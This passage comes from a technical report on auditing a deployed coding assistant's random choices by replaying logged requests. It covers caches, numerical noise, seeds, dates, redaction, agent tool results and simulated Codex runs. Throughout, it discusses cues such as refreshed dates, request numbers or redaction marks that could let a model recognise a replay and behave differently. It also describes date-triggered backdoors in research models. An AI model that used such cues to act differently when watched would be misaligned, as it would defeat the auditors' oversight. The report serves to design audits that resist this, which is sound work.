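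Tests of the same embedding model showed that cache hits can slightly alter a result. When the researchers sent one prompt 25 times, most responses took around 0.09 seconds and were identical to each other. Other responses took about 0.035 seconds and were probably cache hits. Each number in them differed by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 from the corresponding number in the slower responses. The researchers suspect that the cache stored its contents at lower precision.

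Later studies rely less on timing. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, recording both response times and the number of cached tokens that some providers report. The reported counts revealed a cache at OpenAI that timing alone missed, and at Groq the average cache hit was slower than the average miss. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the reported counts, which avoids classifying noisy timings. These counts cover only the provider's prefix cache. If an application has its own response cache, a request answered from that cache never reaches the provider, so the provider's counts don't include it.

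*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), a study that resembles a replay audit, looked for response caches. It sent prompts such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100 to 165 models, usually 30 times each, through the gateway OpenRouter. A response cache would have repeated a single answer almost instantly. In 2,040 cases a model gave the same answer every time, but none of those answers came back fast enough to suggest a cache.

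Repetition alone would have been poor evidence, because models repeat themselves anyway. For a typical prompt, the most common answer made up 71% of the responses, and Qwen3-Max gave 42 as its random number every time.

### Why the same request can give different answers at temperature zero

A language model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where the sampler adds no randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes the variation mainly to server load.

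Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. The code splits up the model's sums differently for different batch sizes, so the probabilities for the same spreadsheet request may differ very slightly between a quiet hour and a busy one. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one comes out ahead, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

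Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that outputs vary because a chip's parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. It points out that multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip gives identical results every time. The model's computation is also repeatable when the batch is exactly the same.

To measure the effect, the lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then repeated the test with batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

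Batch-invariant code is slower. In the lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary code and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output slowed the whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic serving is largely confined to debugging and verification. An auditor can therefore expect most production answers to come from systems without deterministic serving.

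Numerical noise has sources besides batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type of chip, the number of chips and the number format also change outputs at temperature zero. Reusing cached prefixes can change them too. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero, with a fixed seed and one request at a time. Without prefix reuse, repeated runs agreed on every token in all ten configurations. For Qwen2.5-7B on one serving program, turning on prefix reuse changed the output in 37% of the tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with four-bit weights.

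These percentages are high partly because each task involved about ten requests and counted if even one token changed. A separate test on single questions found no detectable net change in accuracy. Still, the results give some reason to doubt Anthropic's promise, in its *Prompt caching* documentation, that the response is the same with or without the cache. The experiments used open-source serving software, so they do not refute that promise for Anthropic's own system, but an auditor should test it.

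Replays are especially prone to this effect because twenty copies sent in quick succession will mostly hit the prefix cache, whereas the system may have computed the user's original request from scratch. In principle, a model could use the resulting rounding differences as a sign that it is in a replay. That seems far-fetched, but an auditor can rule it out by matching the cache conditions.

### What numerical noise does to an audit

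An auditor can't require a replay to reproduce the logged text exactly. Even with the recorded seed, a rerun can pick a different token where two options are nearly tied. A replay audit only needs the choices to follow the same distribution as in production.

Numerical noise can also be mistaken for deliberate variety. In the Feynman test the sampler made no random choices, yet the most common completion made up only 7.8% of the completions. An auditor who treated every distinct text as its own choice class would calculate a min-entropy of −log₂ 0.078, or about 3.7 bits, and conclude that the model satisfied the 3-bit rule. Classes that fit the choice being audited remove much of this noise. For example, grouping the completions by how they name the birthplace gives classes of 992 and 8, with a min-entropy of about 0.01 bits and a match rate of 0.98.

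Numerical noise from batching can change the choice itself. Suppose the assistant runs at temperature zero and gives libraries 3 and 7 almost equal probabilities. Which one it picks then depends on the server's load. Replays spread over a busy day might split evenly between the two, while at night, when requests arrive one at a time, every user gets library 7. To detect this, an auditor can run some replays one at a time or with batch-invariant code. If the variety disappears, it came from differences in the arithmetic between batches.

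At higher temperatures, fresh random numbers supply most of the variety, and the noise only shifts the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts in four open models by running test questions alongside varying sets of other prompts. The shifts were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for probabilities near 0 or 1. A library at the 1/8 limit is inside that range, while one at 1/16 is below it, so the noise may matter most for an assistant that only just obeys the rule.

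### Seeds and temperature

A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the sampler's randomness, which a fixed seed controls, from numerical noise in the arithmetic, which batch-invariant serving controls.

Developers often fix the seed to make results easier to repeat. If the replays reuse that seed, the sampler may draw the random number 0.40 every time, and an assistant that gives all 16 libraries equal probability will return library 7 in every replay. Numerical noise can make this error harder to spot because a few replays may still differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, which diverged only occasionally and at a small number of token positions. A fixed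 seed could therefore make an unbiased assistant look like one that strongly prefers library 7 and occasionally picks another.

A small pool of seeds causes a milder version of the problem. If the system picks each replay's seed at random from K possibilities, two replays share a seed with probability 1/K. Replays that share a seed always match, apart from numerical noise, so the cache formula applies with h = 1/K. With ten seeds, the expected match rate of an even draw rises from 1/16 (about 0.06) to about 0.16, which is enough to cause a false alarm.

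If production also uses one fixed seed, the alarm is justified. Users who send the same request get the same library, and someone who knew the seed and could run the model could predict which one. The fault is then in the serving system, and replays with fresh seeds would show that the model itself spreads its probability evenly across libraries.

Replaying at the wrong temperature can hide a violation. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the assistant runs at 0.5 in production, but the log omits this and the auditor uses 1. The replays show library 7 at 12% and the other fifteen at about 5.9% each, which satisfies the 1/8 rule. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which raises library 7 to 22% and breaks the rule. Replaying at a lower temperature than in production exaggerates any preference.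 Settings that exclude unlikely tokens can also distort the result if they differ between production and replay.

### Routing between models and silent updates

One model name can cover many deployments. A gateway may pass requests to several companies that host the same open model, and a product may send simple requests to a small model and harder ones to a large one. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that each claimed to serve the same model, and measured how much the distributions of their answers differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, two providers of the same model by 0.23, and two different models by 0.46. Ten of the 34 pairs differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that the reasons may be harmless, such as updated weights or weights stored at lower precision.

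Routing can make fixed choices look random. If 16 deployments of the assistant each always pick a different library, and the router spreads the replays evenly among them, the match rate is 1/16, the same as for an even draw from the 16 libraries. Grouping the replays by deployment shows a match rate of 1 within each group.

Users might not benefit from the variety between copies. OpenAI, for example, routes requests partly by their opening tokens, so that they reach a machine with a matching prefix cache. Under such a system, one customer's requests could keep going to the same copy and getting the same library.

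Weights also change over time. Services often offer a name such as "latest" for whichever version is current, and Bruckner excluded such names because they do not identify a single model. If the developer updates the assistant on Wednesday, Friday's replays test the new version, not the one that wrote Monday's script. An update could hide an earlier violation or make a previously sound assistant look biased. To keep old logs auditable, the developer has to keep the old weights and the software that served them.

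### What to log and what to switch off

The model's input includes more than the customer's message. OpenAI adds hidden instructions, and Anthropic's system writes settings for the model's thinking and effort into the prompt. A log that leaves these out can't support an exact replay. A prefix cache can help check whether the replayed input matches the original, because it reuses only exact matches. OpenAI offers a diagnostic that compares a request's cache reuse with that of an earlier response, but it works only for recent requests because cached entries expire.

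For each production request and each replay, log:

- the complete sequence of input tokens, including templates, hidden instructions and any settings that the system writes into the prompt;
- whether the answer came from the model or a response cache, and for a cached answer, the request that first produced it;
- the number of input tokens read from a prefix cache, which OpenAI reports as `cached_tokens` and Anthropic as `cache_read_input_tokens`;
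- the temperature, any rule for excluding unlikely tokens, and the seed or the method of choosing it;
- the exact version of the weights and their number format, with a checksum rather than a name such as "latest";
- the deployment that handled the request, its hardware and software versions and, if available, the batch size.

During the replays, switch off:

- every response cache, including those in the application and in any gateway;
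- fixed and reused seeds, so that each replay gets fresh random numbers;
- automatic routing, fallback to other models and automatic updates;
- prefix caching in at least some replays, to see whether the choices change. On OpenAI's newer models, explicit mode with no marked breakpoints does this, and Anthropic's cache stays off unless the request enables it. Check that the reported count is zero, because in the experiments of *Same Request, Different Answer* a command to erase the cache reported success but left the contents in place.

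## Timestamps, identifiers and redacted text

A stateless model has no clock, so without a date in its input it can only guess the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' guesses fall within a year of the end of their post-training data. The guess comes from the weights, so it will be the same in a replay a month later.

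Most products therefore supply the date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a slot for the current date and time. Many open models come with a *chat template*, code that turns a conversation into the model's input. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) lists templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI that insert a date, almost always today's.

An exact replay keeps the old date, so the date gives nothing away.

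### One refreshed date line

The harness, the program that sends the replays, can put the wrong date in the input. Suppose it stored only the user's message from Monday, "Write a script to total today's orders in orders_2026-11-09.xlsx", and rebuilds the rest of the input on Friday. The template takes the date from the computer's clock, so the replayed input contains Friday's date instead of Monday's.

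Suppose also that the assistant picks one of the 16 libraries uniformly at random when the date line is later than every date in the request, and otherwise picks library 7.

| Call | Date line | Date in the request | Library | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, Monday | 9 November | 9 November | always 7 | 1 |
| Exact replay, Friday | 9 November | 9 November | always 7 | 1 |
| Rebuilt replay, Friday | 13 November | 9 November | even draw | 1/16 |

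The rebuilt replay violates the second premise, that the input must be the same token for token. The other three premises still hold, so checking the weights, settings and random numbers would not reveal the fault. The assistant's rule would trigger wrongly when a real user asked about an old file, but the assistant would then miss only a few uses of library 7.

Some models comment when the dates in their input conflict. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulations, reported in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that OpenAI's service adds the current date to GPT-5's input. In a simulation set on 10 August 2026, gpt-5-mini noted that its system date was 17 September 2025. It then began to question other details, such as how easily suppliers accepted payment. A reader suggested replacing the scenario's date with today's, but Andon Labs wanted to repeat the same test on later models. Shifting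 every date in a replay would also change the input, and a search for dates would miss phrases such as "the day after the election".

Customers may be unable to stop a provider from adding a date to their prompts. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes telling four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. The model gpt-5.2 gave that date, but gpt-5-mini gave 12 February. If customers cannot set the date the provider adds, only the provider can run an exact replay.

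### How much the date changes ordinary answers

A refreshed date can also distort an audit of a model with no hidden aims. Zahran and colleagues ran six open models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, changing only the date. Reruns with the same date matched exactly. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, the text of the final answer changed in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. In the median combination of model and benchmark, the answers to 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the batch size.

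At temperature zero, all the probability is on one answer, so the probability of a correct answer is either 0 or 1 for each question. A 6.6% switch rate therefore means this probability moved by 0.066 on average. The study did not measure free choices or sampling at higher temperatures, where the shifts could be larger or smaller.

Overall accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Similarly, an auditor who compared the library totals in production and replay could find close agreement even if the choice had changed on many individual inputs.

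Refreshed dates are especially misleading when an auditor follows up on suspicious answers. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B under one date. With that date restored, all 786 produced identical responses. Under eight other plausible dates, between 15% and 32% failed. Answers chosen for being unusual may be sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so replaying them with a new date can produce normal answers in some cases.

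None of the eleven evaluation packages that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default, so a harness built on one will probably insert the current date. Sending the logged input unchanged avoids this. Rebuilding the input with the old date isn't enough, because other parts of the template change too. For example, between 30 October and 9 November 2026, Anthropic edited the Opus 5 prompt to name Claude Fable 5.2 instead of 5.1 among its newest models. Outsiders often can't rebuild the prompt, since Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version for each current model and says that other chats use unpublished ones.

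### Request numbers and user identifiers

If request numbers rise with every call, the model can infer from a new number that the call is recent. A user identifier can be even more revealing. If the harness runs under the auditor's account and the template inserts the account name, every replay contains a name that appeared in no customer's request.

New request numbers can also make a fixed choice look random. Suppose the assistant divides the request number by 16 and uses the remainder to choose one of 16 libraries. Exact replays return the same library every time. But if the harness gives twenty replays consecutive new numbers, the replays return all 16 libraries and then repeat four of them. Of the 190 pairs of replays, 4 match. That is about 2%, compared with the 6.25% expected from a uniform random draw. Timestamps that include seconds can cause the same error.

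The replay should copy the logged identifiers. If billing software requires a unique number for each call, the harness can keep the new number out of the model's input.

### Redaction makes a variant, not a copy

Companies often remove names and account details before they let anyone study their logs, as OpenAI did with the conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed. Like refreshing a date, this changes the tokens, so the model receives a close variant of the original input rather than the exact copy the audit assumes. A mark such as "[REDACTED]" also shows that someone has processed the text.

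*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares original and anonymised inputs on eleven benchmarks. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 when each name was replaced with its own numbered label, and 0.52 when all names were replaced with the same mark. On questions about retrieved documents, numbered labels lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.32.

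In one case the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with labels in a question about eclipses, and the model's answer changed from correct to wrong. In another, the output included a comment that the meaning of the labels was unclear. Adding a warning that the text was anonymised made no clear difference with GPT-4o mini, so an auditor can't expect an explanatory note to restore the original behaviour.

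*LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large the mismatch is. A small model answered 50 prompts containing personal details, once as written and once with placeholders for those details, and a judge preferred the answer to the original 78% of the time. If redaction had no effect, a judge unaffected by the answers' order would prefer each answer half the time, so the average distance δ must be at least about 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28.

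The choice of library may shift less than the full text does, and a sample of 50 is small. But if δ were 0.28 for that choice, a library that appeared in 6.25% of replays could have a probability of up to 34% in production, so the audit could not show that the assistant obeys the 1/8 rule.

Realistic substitutes are less conspicuous, but they still change the input. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, replace personal details, including dates, with consistent fake values of the same type. If the software changes the date in the user's message but not the one in the system prompt, the two dates conflict, a problem that an exact replay avoids.

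### Three ways to handle private logs

The most accurate option is to replay the raw inputs inside the privacy boundary, meaning the systems and staff already allowed to handle them. A script there can identify the library each program uses and release only the counts. An outside auditor would have to trust the company to run the script correctly, or find a way to check that it did. The replays must also finish before the company deletes the logs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, for example, mentions a 30-day retention policy for Claude Fable 5.

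A product can also use placeholders in production. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a system that replaces "Sarah Chen" with "Ashley Wise" before the model sees the request, then restores the real name in the reply. Since the model received the substituted text in production, an auditor can replay that input exactly, provided the harness reuses the recorded substitutes instead of drawing new ones.

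Users may get worse answers as a result. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), which proposes a similar system, shows a competing tool losing most of a reply while restoring the real values. An auditor should therefore classify the reply as the model wrote it, before any real values are restored.

If neither option is possible for the whole log, an auditor can accept some error and estimate it. The company replays a random sample of inputs inside the boundary, each in both raw and redacted form. If library 7 appears in 20% of the raw replays of an input and 8% of the redacted ones, δ for that input is at least about 0.12, apart from sampling error. An assistant that treated redaction marks as a sign of an audit would show a large gap between the two. This suits a company that can allow a few hundred raw replays but not hundreds of thousands.

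### Behaviour that depends on a later date

Exact replays cannot show how a model will respond to dates or events that have not yet appeared in its inputs. Suppose the assistant picks evenly among the libraries until 1 January 2027 and always picks library 7 from then on. It will pass every replay of its 2026 traffic. All four premises hold and the audit is right about those inputs, but it cannot detect the change in January.

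Researchers have built models that behave this way. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues recount in *SilentCall* (2026) that Hubinger and colleagues trained models in 2024 whose harmful behaviour depended on cues such as the stated year and survived safety training. Also in 2024, Price and colleagues built models with hidden behaviour triggered by news headlines from after the models' training data ended. *ContextBench* (2025) included models with such triggers in a benchmark for methods that search for them. The agents in *SilentCall* worked normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then misbehaved on at least 99.6% of requests.

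Researchers planted the trigger in all these cases, so the results show that such behaviour is possible, not that it arises on its own. But Zahran and colleagues found a milder dependence in unaltered models. January dates, for example, shifted Llama-3.2-3B's output five times as much as its median date did.

An auditor could put a future date into old inputs, but that would turn them into test inputs. The new date might expose a trigger that depends only on the date line. A trigger that depends on a particular event would be harder to expose, because the auditor doesn't know what the news will say. A commenter on the Andon Labs post made the same point about simulating the internet of a future year.

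Auditing therefore has to continue on a random share of new traffic for as long as the model is in use. Other changes over time also make this necessary. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. They also note that world events and seasons change what users ask.

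### How long a change can go unnoticed

Let s be the share of requests that the auditor replays, and d the probability that replays of an affected input reveal the violation. Each affected request then leads to detection with probability sd. The average number of affected requests up to the first detection is 1/(sd), and with 95% probability the number is no more than about

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sd) ≈ 3/(sd).

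Traffic volume determines how quickly the affected requests accumulate but changes neither figure. The table is based on the assumptions that d is 0.9, 100 of the 100,000 daily requests are affected, and the auditor replays each sampled input twenty times.

| Share replayed | Average affected requests up to detection | 95% limit | Days to reach the 95% limit | Extra model calls, relative to traffic |
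|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 111 | about 330 | 3.3 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1,111 | about 3,300 | 33 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 11,111 | about 33,000 | 333 | 0.2% |

Running the replays in a weekly batch adds up to a week to the delay. Waiting for more evidence before acting adds more. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would be sure to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only once it had appeared ten times in the sample. The average wait for ten appearances would be ten times as long as the wait for one.

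A brief change is much harder to catch. If the assistant picks library 7 only in the three programs its plan requires, an audit of 0.1% of traffic misses all three with probability 0.999³, or about 99.7%.

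## Tool results in replayed agent runs

A coding assistant that works as an *agent* reads files, runs commands and searches the web, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. These results come from outside the model and can change from day to day, so an agent run is harder to replay than a single answer.

### An agent run as a series of calls

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. A program on the user's computer sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. The model replies either with a message for the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the call and its output to the previous input, and sends the result to the model. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

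The model's only information about earlier steps is in the transcript it receives, so the argument for replay applies to each call separately. Each input is an exact prefix of the next, at least until the program replaces a long transcript with a summary. An auditor can therefore recover the input to an earlier step by truncating a later one. The *cut point* is where the auditor truncates the transcript and has the model continue.

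The log must contain the whole transcript, which a record of the requests may not include. Yu and Nathan (2026) report in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that most Codex traffic now uses a lasting connection over which the program sends only new items. OpenAI's server keeps the earlier items in memory and adds the new ones. This memory is lost when the connection closes, so the developer has to log the assembled input before then.

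Rebuilding the input later is risky for agents too. Codex tells the model which folder it is working in, and a harness on the auditor's computer might insert a different one. Bolin mentions an early bug that caused some tools to be listed in an inconsistent order, which would change the input even if the tools were the same.

### Frozen, live and simulated results

Suppose a customer asked the assistant on Monday to add a spreadsheet export to an existing program. The assistant searched a catalogue of libraries, wrote code that imports library 7, ran the tests and reported that it had finished. On Friday an auditor wants to know how likely the assistant was to choose each of the other libraries.

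The auditor can *freeze* the tool results. The harness sends the logged transcript up to the cut point, including Monday's search results, and records the next action without carrying it out. The input is an exact copy, so nothing in it can reveal the replay. But each replay covers only one step. If the assistant sends a different search query, the log doesn't contain the results, and the replay has to stop.

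A *live* replay calls the tools again and lets the assistant finish the task. The input matches the original only until a tool returns something new, which may happen immediately. By Friday the customer's program already contains Monday's code, so the first file the assistant reads may import library 7. This could reveal the replay, and it gives even an honest assistant a reason to pick library 7 again.

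Live tool calls can do damage. If Monday's run emailed the customer or charged a credit card, twenty live replays would send twenty more emails or make twenty more charges. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model with live tools could leak sensitive information or damage systems during the test. Auditing a model already in use carries the same risk of damage, from actions that no user requested.

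Some tools are safer to call again than others. Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world. By default, it treats an unlabeled tool as able to change things, potentially destructive, unsafe to repeat and connected to outside systems. The labels are only hints, so an auditor shouldn't trust them when they come from an unknown developer. Even a tool that only reads data can return a different result when called again later.

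With *simulated* results, a second model writes what each tool might have returned. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses this approach for training. It gives the simulator a reference conversation and tells it to reuse any related results there, and otherwise to generate reasonable ones. The replay can then continue past the first action without touching real systems, but everything after the cut point may contain mistakes that reveal the simulation.

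Time is one source of such mistakes. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, has a category for agents that treat their environment as simulated. They do so mostly because they notice the clock advances with each tool call.

| Tool results | What stays exact | What can reveal the replay | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The whole input to one step | Nothing in the input | None if the harness doesn't carry out the action |
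| Live | The input until a tool returns something new | Changed files, later dates, traces of the first run | Repeated payments or messages, deleted data, leaks |
| Simulated | The input up to the cut point | Inconsistent, implausible or badly timed results | Little, if the simulator cannot change real systems |

### Measuring a whole run one step at a time

Frozen replays can measure the model's randomness over a whole run, even though none of them goes beyond one action. Let X₁ be the first input, A₁ the first action and O₁ the tool's result. The second input X₂ consists of X₁, A₁ and O₁, and so on. For a given first input, the probability of a run is

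Pr(run) = Pr(A₁ | X₁) · Pr(O₁ | X₁, A₁) · Pr(A₂ | X₂) · Pr(O₂ | X₂, A₂) · …

The factors for the actions depend on the model, and those for the results depend on the tools. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the product into a sum. Averaging over all runs then gives

entropy of the run = [H(A₁ | X₁) + H(A₂ | X₂) + …] + [H(O₁ | X₁, A₁) + H(O₂ | X₂, A₂) + …].

H(Aₜ | Xₜ) is the average Shannon entropy of the action at step t, over the transcripts that lead up to it. The first bracket is the model's contribution. Information theorists call it the *causally conditioned entropy* of the actions, because each action is conditioned only on what came before it. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) gives the same split for any two sequences that influence each other over time. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) applies the entropy formula to an agent's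 actions and the states it encounters.

Each term in the first bracket requires a sample of transcripts at their production frequencies and the distribution of the next action after each transcript. The log provides the transcripts, including tool results, and frozen replays sample the next actions. No tool has to run, because an action is only text until a program carries it out. Since averages add, the auditor can measure each step separately and add up the results.

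This also works for runs of different lengths, because ending the run counts as an action and the steps after it contribute zero. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves the corresponding result for single tokens. If the entropy of the whole answer is finite, the sum of the token entropies along one sampled answer is an unbiased estimate of it.

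Replaying every step of a 200-step run twenty times would take 4,000 calls. An auditor can instead pick one step of each run at random, replay it twenty times and multiply its entropy by the number of steps. The expected result is the same, but the estimate is noisier.

### Four queries and four libraries

Suppose the assistant can search the catalogue with four equally natural queries. Each query returns a different four of the 16 libraries, all equally suitable. The assistant picks a query at random and then a library at random from the results. Each choice contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the model contributes 4 bits in total. Counting whole runs gives the same answer, because there are 16 equally likely pairs of query and library, and log₂ 16 = 4.

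In a replay of only the second step, each listed library has a probability of 1/4, which breaks the rule that no library's probability may exceed 1/8. But over the whole run, each of the 16 libraries has a probability of 1/16, which satisfies the rule. An entropy requirement for agents therefore has to specify whether it covers a single step or the whole run.

The tools can also add randomness of their own:

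| Behaviour of the assistant | Query | Library, given the results | Model's contribution | Entropy of the library across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the query, then draws a library | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Draws the query, then takes the first library listed | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Always sends one query, then draws a library | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
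| Always sends one query, then takes the first library in a list that the catalogue shuffles | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

In the last row, all the variety comes from the catalogue, and whoever controls the order of the search results controls which library the assistant chooses. Frozen replays would reveal this by returning the same library every time. Live replays would return all four libraries about equally often, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the assistant chooses at random.

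At each step, the auditor must condition only on earlier tool results. Tsur and colleagues show that also conditioning on later results can only lower the entropy. For example, if the search results page repeats the query, anyone who sees the page knows which query the assistant sent. An auditor who grouped logged runs by their search results and measured how much the queries varied within each group would find 0 bits of entropy at the first step instead of 2 bits.

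The sum should also leave out differences in wording, which the auditor can do by sorting the actions at each step into choice classes before computing the entropy. If the assistant commits to a library in a written plan, the choice belongs to the step with the plan, and the later import correctly adds 0 bits.

### What the sum can hide

The sum is an average over logged runs, so it can be high even when a small group of runs has no randomness. Suppose the assistant contributes 4 bits in 99% of runs, but in the 1% that handle payments it always sends the same query and picks library 7. The average is still 3.96 bits. The auditor should look at the entropy for each transcript as well as the sum.

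Shannon entropy can also be high when one option is far too likely. If library 7 has a probability of 1/2 and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the Shannon entropy is about 2.95 bits, but the min-entropy is only 1 bit.

An auditor also cannot replace Shannon entropy with min-entropy and add up the steps in the same way. For example, an assistant might send query A or query B with equal probability, then always pick library 7 after A but draw evenly from all 16 libraries after B. The average min-entropy is 1 bit at the first step and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 bits at the second, for a total of 3 bits. But the most likely sequence, "query A, library 7", has a probability of 1/2, so the min-entropy of the whole run is only 1 bit.

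Skórski (2017), in *Strong Chain Rules for Min-Entropy under Few Bits Spoiled*, notes that min-entropies don't add across steps as Shannon entropies do, but that adding the worst-case values for each step gives a lower bound on the total. In this example, the worst case is 1 bit at the first step and 0 at the second, and the bound of 1 bit is exact. In general, if no action at step t ever has a probability above Pₜ, no sequence of actions can have a probability above P₁ · P₂ · …. A sample of logged runs can't establish these limits, because they must hold for every transcript that could arise.

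With small samples, treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities also underestimates entropy on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the shortfall as about (r − 1)/(2n) nats for r options and a large number n of samples, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For four equally likely queries and twenty replays, that is 0.11 bits. Both the two-step example and an even draw from all 16 libraries at one step have 4 bits of entropy, but their estimates would average about 3.8 and 3.4 bits respectively.

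Auditing more runs doesn't remove this error, because each run's estimate of the assistant's randomness is too low on average. The error therefore tends to cause false alarms rather than missed violations.

Corrections for small samples exist, but none works perfectly. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) draws five completions at each reasoning step and considers a standard correction, which adds (K − 1)/(2n) nats to the entropy estimate when K different answers appear among n samples. With five samples, it adds at most 0.4 nats (0.58 bits). In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) point out that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution, and that studies of language models typically use only about ten samples. Their method estimates the total probability of the options that the sample missed. In simulations with ten samples, it had the lowest average error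 of the methods they compared whenever there were more options than samples.

A developer can sometimes avoid sampling by reading the model's token probabilities. If the library's name is a single token immediately after the cut point, its 16 probabilities give the entropy exactly. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to longer texts by computing the exact entropy of each next token and averaging over sampled continuations. Two to four continuations were enough for very stable estimates.

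### OpenAI's simulated Codex runs

An auditor needs new tool results to see what the assistant would do after a query it didn't send in production, because frozen replays can't show this. OpenAI has tested how realistic simulated tool results can be. Its main work on replay used ChatGPT conversations, but Williams and colleagues also studied coding agents. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary OpenAI published in June, also covers coding agents.

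The researchers wanted to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI. They randomly sampled about 120,000 of employees' Codex runs from those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs. The researchers kept each conversation up to the last user message and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn, while a separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

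They gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original run.** If GPT-5.5 made the same tool call as before, the simulator could return the same result, and for a similar call it could adapt the old one. It could also reproduce temporary failures, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. This aid helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator had the right version of the codebase in a container (an isolated software environment), including files not yet under version control. It could run commands there and return the real output, as long as they needed no network or other outside systems.
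- **A database of past tool calls.** The simulator could look up calls and results from other conversations to see what a tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator could query network services to work out what a call would probably have returned, without being able to change anything.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then received the shared beginning of a conversation and two versions of the final turn in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

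AI agents had tuned the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge more demanding.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 repeat its own runs with simulated tools. OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour matched those in the real runs "just about, within error bars". This is better evidence about behaviour than the judge's verdicts, but average rates can hide changes on individual inputs.

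### Why fooling the judge is not enough

If a judge picks the real version in 88.4% of pairs, the total variation distance δ between real and simulated runs is at least 0.884 − 0.5, or about 0.38. At 50.5%, the lower bound falls to 0.005, but the true distance could still be large if the judge misses a clue that another model would detect.

There is reason to think this judge overlooked some differences. Different models had produced the two versions, and GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories, so the two sets of runs did differ. The judge was also based on the same model as the simulator and may have shared its blind spots. And since the agents had tuned the simulator against this judge, the tuning may have removed only the mistakes that this judge catches.

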